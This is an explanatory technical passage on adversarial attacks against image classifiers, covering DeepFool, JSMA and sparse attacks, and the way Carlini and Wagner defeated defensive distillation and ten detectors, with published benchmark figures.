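DeepFool estimates the distance to each class by dividing its logit gap by the length of the gradient difference, so the nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. If one class's logit is 1 below the predicted class's, with a gradient difference of length 5, and another's is 2 below, with a gradient difference of length 20, the estimated distances are 0.2 and 0.1, and DeepFool moves toward the second class.

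For a general ℓp norm, the distance in step 2 becomes |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖_q. In step 3, each input value changes by |f′ₖ|·|w′|^(q−1)·sign(w′) / ‖w′ₖ‖_q^q, where w′ is that value's entry in w′ₖ. In ℓ∞ this reduces to |f′ₖ|·sign(w′ₖ) / ‖w′ₖ‖₁, which resembles an FGSM step with a size calculated by the attack. These formulas don't keep pixel values within their limits. *MiniFool* (2025), which develops a related attack for particle physics, objects that DeepFool can produce negative pixel values, which are physically impossible in such data.

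### The comparison with FGSM and L-BFGS

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored each network by dividing the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by that of its image and averaging the ratios over the test images. A lower score means the attack found smaller perturbations relative to the images.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
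| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS, and it found them more than 30 times faster. On GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged about a five-hundredth of the image's L2 norm, 25 times smaller than for FGSM.

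The comparison with FGSM is less fair. FGSM does not search for a smallest perturbation, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose, for each network, the smallest ε that fooled it on 90% of the images, though a smaller ε would have been enough for most of those images. Measuring perturbations in ℓ2 also puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. When they measured both attacks in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were two to three times larger than DeepFool's, compared with three and a half to five times in ℓ2. They still used a single ε for all images.

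### Training on perturbations of the wrong size

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the four smaller networks for five more passes over the training set, using only perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's images increased the smallest perturbation that DeepFool could find by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network, and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. Training on FGSM's images could make the networks less robust than before, and it raised Network in Network's error on ordinary images from 11.5% to 21.2%.

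Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To check, they trained a network on DeepFool's perturbations at their original size and at two and three times that size. The larger ones left the network less robust because they can make training labels wrong. In one example, a 1 with an enlarged perturbation starts to look like a 7 but is still labelled 1.

This does not contradict the slight gain in accuracy that Goodfellow and colleagues got from FGSM training, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained only on a fixed set of perturbed images. The latter group's robustness gains are also uncertain, because they used DeepFool both to generate the training images and to measure robustness. A different attack might have found smaller perturbations.

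An experiment in the DeepFool paper showed that the choice of attack can change the conclusion about a network's robustness. It trained Network in Network on FGSM examples with a lower learning rate and tracked robustness with both DeepFool and FGSM. DeepFool detected a loss of robustness after the first training pass that FGSM missed, and FGSM exaggerated the later improvement.

### One perturbation for many images

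DeepFool computes a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used it to build a single perturbation, v, that changes the labels of most images:

1. Start with v = 0 and go through a set of images one at a time.
2. If adding v does not change an image's label, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that does, and add it to v.
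3. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the closest perturbation within the budget.
4. Go through the set again until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

The resulting perturbations, computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. These figures include images that the network had already misclassified. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30% of labels.

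The perturbations also transferred between networks. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of labels on each of five other networks, though one made for GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46%. An attacker with a good universal perturbation v can therefore attack a new image by adding v to it, without access to the target network or any other computation for that image.

Universal perturbations are expected for a linear classifier with two classes, because the gradient is the same everywhere and one perturbation lowers every score by the same amount. A deep network's boundary could face a different way near each image, in which case no single direction should work much better than a random one. A random perturbation has to be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial one, the same factor as in the linear explanation. For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random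 perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 on the 0–255 scale. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random ones of that length changed 10%.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" concluded that the decision boundary has a similar orientation near different images. To test this, the researchers collected the directions of the smallest perturbations for many images and found the 100 dimensions that captured most of their variation. A random perturbation of length 2,000 within those dimensions changed nearly 38% of labels on other images. Shared directions explain part of the universal perturbation's effect, and the rest comes from the algorithm's choice of a particularly harmful direction among them.

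Training on universal perturbations gave little protection. After five extra training passes with a pool of ten perturbations, a newly computed perturbation changed 76.2% of the labels assigned by the network VGG-F, down from 93.7%. A second round with new perturbations raised the figure to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

### Minimum-norm attacks after DeepFool

DeepFool's estimates turned out to be further from the minimum than the 2015 results suggested. The shortest perturbation must end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations often do neither. On a CIFAR-10 network, many of them still changed the label when shortened by nearly 10%. They also measured the cosine similarity between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, where a value of 1 would mean a right angle to the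 boundary. The average was 0.89 for the small LeNet but only 0.14 for ResNet18.

Their attack, SuperDeepFool, corrects the total perturbation once DeepFool has reached the boundary, keeping only the part parallel to the gradient there. If this restores the original label, the attack runs DeepFool again from the new point. In the parabola example, one correction followed by more DeepFool steps shortens the perturbation from 0.552 to 0.539, close to the minimum of 0.538.

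On a ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet, the median perturbation fell from 0.31 with DeepFool to 0.09, while the number of gradient computations rose from 23 to 37. On a robust MNIST network, DeepFool's median was 5.31 and the best attack's was 1.26. DeepFool therefore overestimated the distance more than threefold on the first network and more than fourfold on the second. Because the error varies between networks, DeepFool can rank their robustness wrongly. DeepFool's authors had warned of the same problem with FGSM.

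Two other successors do not calculate each step's length from the slope. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), from 2019, takes only a direction from the gradient and sets the size of the perturbation separately. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), from 2021, extends this approach from ℓ2 to other norms. When the current perturbation fools the network, FMN reduces the permitted size towards that of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it increases the permitted size. Both attacks typically run for 100 to 1,000 steps.

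New attacks usually look best in their authors' own tests. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, therefore ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image they recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. An attack scores 100% if it matches these perturbations on every image. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, the scores include:

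| Network | DDN | FMN | DeepFool | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.5% | 67.2% | 44.3% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 85.2% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6% | 96.4% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Defence that obfuscates gradients | 83.2% | 81.2% | 0.9% | 37.8% |
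| Average | 92.9% | 90.8% | 40.6% | 37.9% |

DDN came first in ℓ2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and FMN was in the top five on both. DeepFool was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, but it needed only about 80 forward and 80 backward passes on the undefended network, while DDN used 1,000 of each.

DeepFool scored 0.9% against the last defence. It fooled that network on every image, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. This is probably because DeepFool divides the network's score by the slope, so its step is much too long where the local slope is misleadingly small. DDN does not use the size of the gradient and was much less affected. FAB, a later attack that also builds on DeepFool's linear approximation, scored between 1% and 2% on the same network.

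The benchmark also casts doubt on the original comparison with FGSM. Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful ε separately for each image, and FGSM then averaged 62.9% in ℓ∞ on the CIFAR-10 networks, against 46.8% for DeepFool. Without the defence that obfuscates gradients, the averages are about 66% and 58%. Much of DeepFool's original advantage in ℓ∞ may therefore have come from running FGSM with one ε for all images.

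SuperDeepFool was not among the attacks in this benchmark, nor in the pool that *Adversarial Frontiers* assembled in 2026, so the evidence for its lead comes from its authors' own tests. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines several minimum-norm attacks and keeps the smallest perturbation found for each image. It favours attacks that succeed where the others fail, and for ℓ2 it left out DDN, the best single attack in the earlier ranking. The paper also shows that a defence's rank can depend heavily on the chosen budget, since varying ε in ℓ2 moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places.

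## The saliency map attack: changing a few pixels by a lot

FGSM and DeepFool change nearly every pixel of an image by a small amount. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes as few pixels as it can but may turn each of them from black to white. JSMA is designed to keep the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation low and puts no limit on its ℓ∞ norm.

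Sparse attacks like this one suit an attacker who can change only a few input features. Papernot and colleagues had malware in mind, because program files are harder to alter than images. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*SparseFool*, 2018) give the example of a few raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign.

The toy classifier has a score of 0.4, and its third input has the largest weight, 3. Lowering that input alone by 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 brings the score to zero, while FGSM reaches zero by moving all four inputs by 0.05 each. Changing only the third input therefore gives a perturbation with a smaller ℓ0 norm but a larger ℓ∞ norm than FGSM's. Sparse attacks on a linear classifier are easy because the attacker can rank the inputs by how far each could move the score and change them in that order. In a neural network, the ranking shifts with every change. Finding the smallest set of pixels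 is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so JSMA uses a rule of thumb.

### The forward derivative and the saliency score

FGSM needs only the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, while JSMA needs the derivative of every class output with respect to each pixel. JSMA's derivatives form the network's Jacobian matrix, which has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries for an MNIST classifier. Papernot and colleagues call this matrix the forward derivative and compute it forwards from the input layer, though backpropagation from each output in turn gives the same numbers.

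They illustrated its use with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, after rounding each to 0 or 1. For the input (1, 0.37), the network outputs 0.11. Raising the second value to 0.43 raises the output to 0.95, although both inputs round to (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. The derivative with respect to the second value spikes near this point and is small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change will have a large effect.

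To turn an image into target class t, JSMA computes two numbers for each pixel i from the logits z:

aᵢ = ∂z_t/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = the sum of ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

The saliency score is aᵢ·|bᵢ| if aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, and zero otherwise. Brightening a pixel with a high score should therefore raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the other logits. A second version of the score, with both signs reversed, finds pixels to darken.

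Few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so JSMA scores pairs, adding up the derivatives of the two pixels first. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The first pixel would raise the target class's logit a lot but fails because it also raises the other logits very slightly. The second pixel offsets that increase with little downside.

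The attack then runs as a loop:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that the attack has not yet changed, and choose the best pair.
3. Set both pixels to 1, the maximum, and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now outputs the target label, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise, return to step 1.

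The loop has no way to undo a choice. A pixel stays white even if later changes make it useless.

### Turning every digit into every other

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, 270,000 times, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for 30,000 MNIST digits. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 pixels over 56 steps. The attack reached the target label in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Each attempt took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

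Some pairs of digits were much harder for the attack than others. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into anything else, and 1 and 7 were hard to reach as targets. This is probably because the attack could only add white to the image, and it is easier to add strokes to a 1 than to hide most of a 0. To compare pairs, Papernot and colleagues defined a hardness measure, which averages the share of changed pixels over the range of success rates that the attack reaches as its limit on changed pixels rises from 0.3% to 38.3%.

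To predict hardness without running the attack, they also proposed an "adversarial distance", equal to 1 minus the share of pixels (in practice, pairs of pixels) with a saliency score above zero at the first step. It matched the measured hardness well on LeNet, and they suggested using its minimum over many images as a measure of a network's robustness. But gradient masking could inflate this measure, because a network whose derivatives had all vanished would get the highest possible distance, 1, whether or not it had adversarial examples.

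The 97% success rate also depends on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack with the same limit on a LeNet-5 that was 99.49% accurate on the test digits, compared with 99.41% for the original network. JSMA succeeded in 87.34% of attempts. On another LeNet-5, with 98.94% accuracy, it succeeded in 96.7%.

### Could people still read the digits?

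Papernot and colleagues showed unaltered and altered digits to 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% when it had changed more.

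Papernot and colleagues concluded that people cannot perceive the perturbations, but their study measured whether participants could still read the digits. Participants could read most of them, but may still have noticed the white specks scattered around them. A simple program could also detect the specks, since the same paper found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for adversarial examples than for ordinary digits.

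### What the saliency score leaves out

The score adds up the derivatives of all the non-target classes with equal weight. Combey and colleagues describe an image to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first three classes and 0 for the rest, with the second class as the target. The attack only has to raise the second class above the first, but JSMA may reject a useful pixel because it also raises the logit of a class whose probability is practically zero.

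Their remedy is to multiply each derivative in the sum by the probability of its class. This follows from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

∂ ln p_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − p_t)·∂z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ pⱼ·∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ, summed over j ≠ t

On the first of the two MNIST networks, the weighting raised the success rate from 87.34% to 96.98%. A further version also gives more weight to pixels that are still far from white, since these have more room to change. Its success rate was 98.68%, and it lowered the average number of changed pixels from 44.6 to 35.5.

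Another way to get this weighting is to replace the logits in JSMA with probabilities. Papernot and colleagues had decided against this because the softmax makes the derivatives extreme, and they reported better results with logits. Later tests gave mixed results. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, took the easiest target for each MNIST digit and needed to change 17.9 pixels on average with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner chose targets at random, and probabilities needed fewer changes on MNIST (45 against 56) but more on CIFAR-10 (110 against 58). The derivatives of the probabilities also almost vanish when a network is very confident. This matters for defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and others published in the same month as JSMA and tested with it.

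Wiyatno and Xu also proposed a variant that considers every class and both brightening and darkening at each step, which removes the need to choose a target or a direction. It reduced the average number of pixels changed from 17.9 to 14.1 on MNIST but raised it from 15.5 to 19.1 on CIFAR-10, so having more options at each step does not guarantee fewer changes overall.

### The cost of searching pairs

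JSMA can quickly score all 306,936 pairs of pixels in an MNIST digit. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 268,203 values. Searching all pairs of these would take about 69 billion (2³⁶) operations at every step. When Carlini and Wagner chose values one at a time instead, the success rate fell sharply, and they therefore recorded JSMA's success on ImageNet as 0%.

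The attack as published needed too much computation to run, so that figure isn't evidence that ImageNet classifiers resist sparse changes. The full search is also unnecessary when the attack uses probabilities. These always add up to 1, so b equals −a and the score of a pair is the square of its summed a. The best pair is therefore the two values with the largest a.

JSMA starts with no pixels and adds to the set, while Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack starts with all of them and removes those that contribute least, until their ℓ2 attack can no longer succeed with the pixels that remain. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on every ImageNet image they tried, changing an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels to produce any wrong label and 410 to reach a random target. On MNIST with random targets, it needed 16 pixels, about a third as many as JSMA. But the attack can be slow. Combey and colleagues found that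 it took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples from one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 100 seconds for their versions of JSMA.

### Later sparse attacks

SparseFool minimises the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because the ℓ0 norm is hard to minimise directly. For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation puts the whole change on the input with the largest weight, like the single change of 0.133 in the toy classifier. DeepFool's formula covers this case, but it ignores the limits on pixel values, which matters far more when a few pixels change by a lot. An ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues clipped the values to the valid range, it fooled the network on only 13% of images.

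SparseFool runs ordinary DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes one value at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. If a value reaches its limit before the image reaches the flat boundary, the attack moves on to the next value. If the label still hasn't changed, the attack repeats these steps from the new image.

| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
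|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.73 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool changed a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and took five to ten seconds per image. The comparison between SparseFool and JSMA is somewhat unfair to JSMA, which aimed at a random target label even though any wrong label counted as a success. SparseFool also changed far more pixels than necessary on CIFAR-10. It needed 13 pixels there, while the one-pixel attack, which uses evolutionary search instead of gradients, typically needed about two.

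More recent attacks usually fix a budget of k pixels, and most count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change, as *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) does. JSMA counts each value separately. Sparse-PGD, one of the leading attacks, splits the perturbation into a mask that marks the chosen pixels and a set of values for them, as *SegPAR* (2026) describes. It adjusts both by following gradients. Sparse-RS swaps random pixels in and out without using gradients, and keeps a swap only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. The current standard, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

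*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains why gradients alone are unreliable for sparse attacks. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack moves a pixel all the way to black or white, and the prediction error grows with the curvature along the way. The paper measured this on two robust ImageNet networks using the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The attacker wants to lower the margin. For the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted falls, the average predicted fall was 0.07 to 0.08, but changing them raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. JSMA can make this error at every step because it always changes the highest-scoring pair of pixels without checking whether the change helped.

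The paper's own attack, GRS, uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and what colour to give them, but accepts a swap only if it lowers the true margin. When GRS accepted every swap, it failed on an additional 9 to 29 percentage points of images. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. The attacker may change up to 5 of an image's 1,024 pixels against the undefended network and up to 20 against the others.

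| Network | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Robust in ℓ∞ (Gowal) | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| Robust in ℓ2 (Sehwag) | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Trained on Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| Trained on Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

Networks made robust to small changes to every pixel have little protection against large changes to 2% of the pixels. Training on sparse attacks helps much more, but it also makes the gradient misleading. On the last two networks, pixels that the gradient ranked high tended to be worse choices to attack than those it ranked low. Evaluating sAT with Sparse-PGD alone would have given a robust accuracy of 75%, more than twice the figure from the random search.

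## Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Defensive distillation was the first prominent defence to look robust because an attack relied on misleading gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. On one MNIST network, distillation cut JSMA's success rate from about 95% to below 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed a few lines of JSMA in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* and got the rate back up to 96.4%.

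### Training on softened labels

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network assigns class probabilities to each training image, and a smaller network learns to reproduce them. The probabilities contain more information than the correct label alone. For example, a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", so the smaller network can learn that the two digits look alike.

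Most trained networks are too confident for this to work well, so distillation divides the logits by a temperature, T, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the usual temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 100 gives 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Defensive distillation uses the same procedure but keeps the second network as large as the first:

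1. Train a network with a high temperature in its softmax.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and store the probabilities as new labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. They expected the weights to retain this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

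They tested the defence with 900 JSMA attempts on each network. Each attempt could change up to 112 values in the image. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Images | No distillation | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.89% | 91% | 24.67% | 1.34% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 92.78% | 67% | 18.23% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The T = 1 column shows that softened labels alone change very little, so nearly all of the effect comes from the temperature.

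Distillation also shrank the gradients. At T = 100, it raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues described this as a reduction by a factor of about 10³⁰ and took it as evidence of a smoother, more robust network. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that FGSM's success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

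### Why the gradient vanished

The argument about sensitivity depends on the logits staying fixed, but training changes them. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can reach the same loss by making its logits 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that this is roughly what happens. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

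Suppose distillation turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 200, 100 and 0. During training, at T = 100, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When the temperature drops to 1, the first probability becomes 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, which is −0.33 for the ordinary network and −4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the distilled one. The derivatives for the other logits are no larger in magnitude. By the chain rule, every term of the input gradient contains one of these derivatives as a factor. The logits are now 100 times more sensitive to each pixel, but that hardly offsets the derivatives' fall by a factor of 10⁴³. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks normally use, 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ rounds to 1, and the computed gradient is exactly zero.

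Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted class and the decision boundary stay the same. A copy of a network with logits 100 times larger would therefore have exactly the same adversarial examples. A distilled network is trained separately, so its boundary can differ, but nothing in the procedure pushes the boundary away from the images. The saturated sigmoid in Biggio and colleagues' PDF classifiers had stopped their attack in the same way.

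The original paper already contained a sign of this saturation. Papernot and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence, counting wrong answers as zero, and got 81.06% at T = 20. The network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its confidence in its correct answers must have averaged about 99.6%.

### Dividing the logits by T

Papernot and colleagues had tested the defence with the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, but the derivatives of those probabilities had vanished. The version that uses logits also fails, because it weights all classes equally, which does more harm when the logits are larger.

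Carlini and Wagner remedied this by dividing the logits by T, applying the softmax, and taking the derivatives of the resulting probabilities. They also chose pixels one at a time instead of in pairs. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the attack reached its target label for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to attack.

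FGSM still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

A repaired JSMA defeats one defence. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner went on to design attacks that bypass the softmax altogether. The main one looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that produces a target label t:

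minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term inside g is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is positive until the label changes to t. The constant κ sets how confidently the network must give the wrong label. Once the target's logit leads by κ, g stops falling and the attack only minimises the size of δ. The constant c multiplies the loss here, so a larger c puts more weight on changing the label. In the L-BFGS attack, c multiplied the size of the perturbation instead.

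The toy classifier from the first section shows how c affects the attack. We can treat its score of 0.4 as the correct class's logit minus the other's, with κ = 0. While the score is positive, the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c(0.4 + w·δ). Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −c·w/2, which changes the score to 0.4 − 9c. With c = 0.02, the score only falls to 0.22, so the attack fails. With c ≈ 0.044, the score reaches zero, and δ is the same perturbation of length 0.094 that DeepFool found. With κ = 0.2, the score has to fall to −0.2, which requires a perturbation of length 0.141.

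If distillation multiplied this classifier's logits by 100, the score would be 40 and its gradient 100w. The best c would fall to about 0.00044, a hundredth of its former value, and δ would not change. A loss on the logits does not saturate because larger logits only rescale it, and the search over c compensates for the change of scale.

Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always worked, but the perturbations were larger than necessary because the first steps moved towards the target label without doing much to keep the distance small. When they compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each, which takes up to 200,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

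To keep pixel values within their limits, the attack replaces them with a new variable, u:

x + δ = ½(tanh(u) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever u is, so any standard optimiser can search over u freely. Clipping the pixels after every step would also keep them in range, but it can disrupt optimisers that use momentum. Finally, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store. If rounding weakens the adversarial example, a further search changes one pixel at a time to repair it.

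The choice of loss matters even without a defence. On an ordinary MNIST network with random targets, the logit loss succeeded every time, while three losses that used probabilities directly succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but with perturbations about 25% larger than the logit loss needed. Carlini and Wagner attribute these differences to probabilities barely changing near the original image and then changing steeply near the boundary. They measured gradients of about one millionth at the start and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large by the end.

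### The other norms, and the results

The ℓ0 version, described in the previous section, removes the pixels that contribute least. It estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the derivative of g with respect to that pixel.

The ℓ∞ norm causes a different problem because it depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows, and can swing back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner penalise the amount by which each change exceeds a threshold, τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, they reduce it by 10% and run the attack again from the last solution. They stop when the attack can no longer keep every change below τ.

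All three attacks produced the target class on every image tested, with or without distillation. The table gives the mean perturbation size for random targets, with distillation at T = 100.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

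Carlini and Wagner concluded that defensive distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation forced their attack to use ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations about 80% larger. Even so, the ℓ∞ perturbation was only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is below the later standard budget of 8/255. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST also made no difference to their attack (the correlation between temperature and mean ℓ2 perturbation was −0.05), although JSMA's success rate fell sharply over the same range.

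On ordinary networks, the ℓ2 attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. When the goal was any wrong label on ImageNet, its perturbations had an average length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The ℓ∞ attack did only slightly better than an iterated version of FGSM. The new ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They used a high κ to make adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, then gave them to the distilled one. Nearly all of them transferred at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks. They recommended testing transfer this way for any defence, since the attack works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

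### Ten detectors

Many researchers then turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

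For one detector, Gong and others trained a second network to separate ordinary digits from adversarial ones. It caught 98% of adversarial examples from an attack not designed to evade it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into one classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". If D is the detector's score, positive for suspicious images, the eleventh logit is (D + 1) times the largest of the other ten. If that largest logit is 10, a D of 0.2 makes the eleventh 12 and the image is classified as adversarial, while a D of −0.2 makes it 8 and the image is classified as a digit. The usual ℓ2 attack on this merged classifier succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than on the unprotected network.

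Another detector flagged images with unusual patterns in their finest components. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the border of each image are nearly always black and typical attacks change them slightly. The difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

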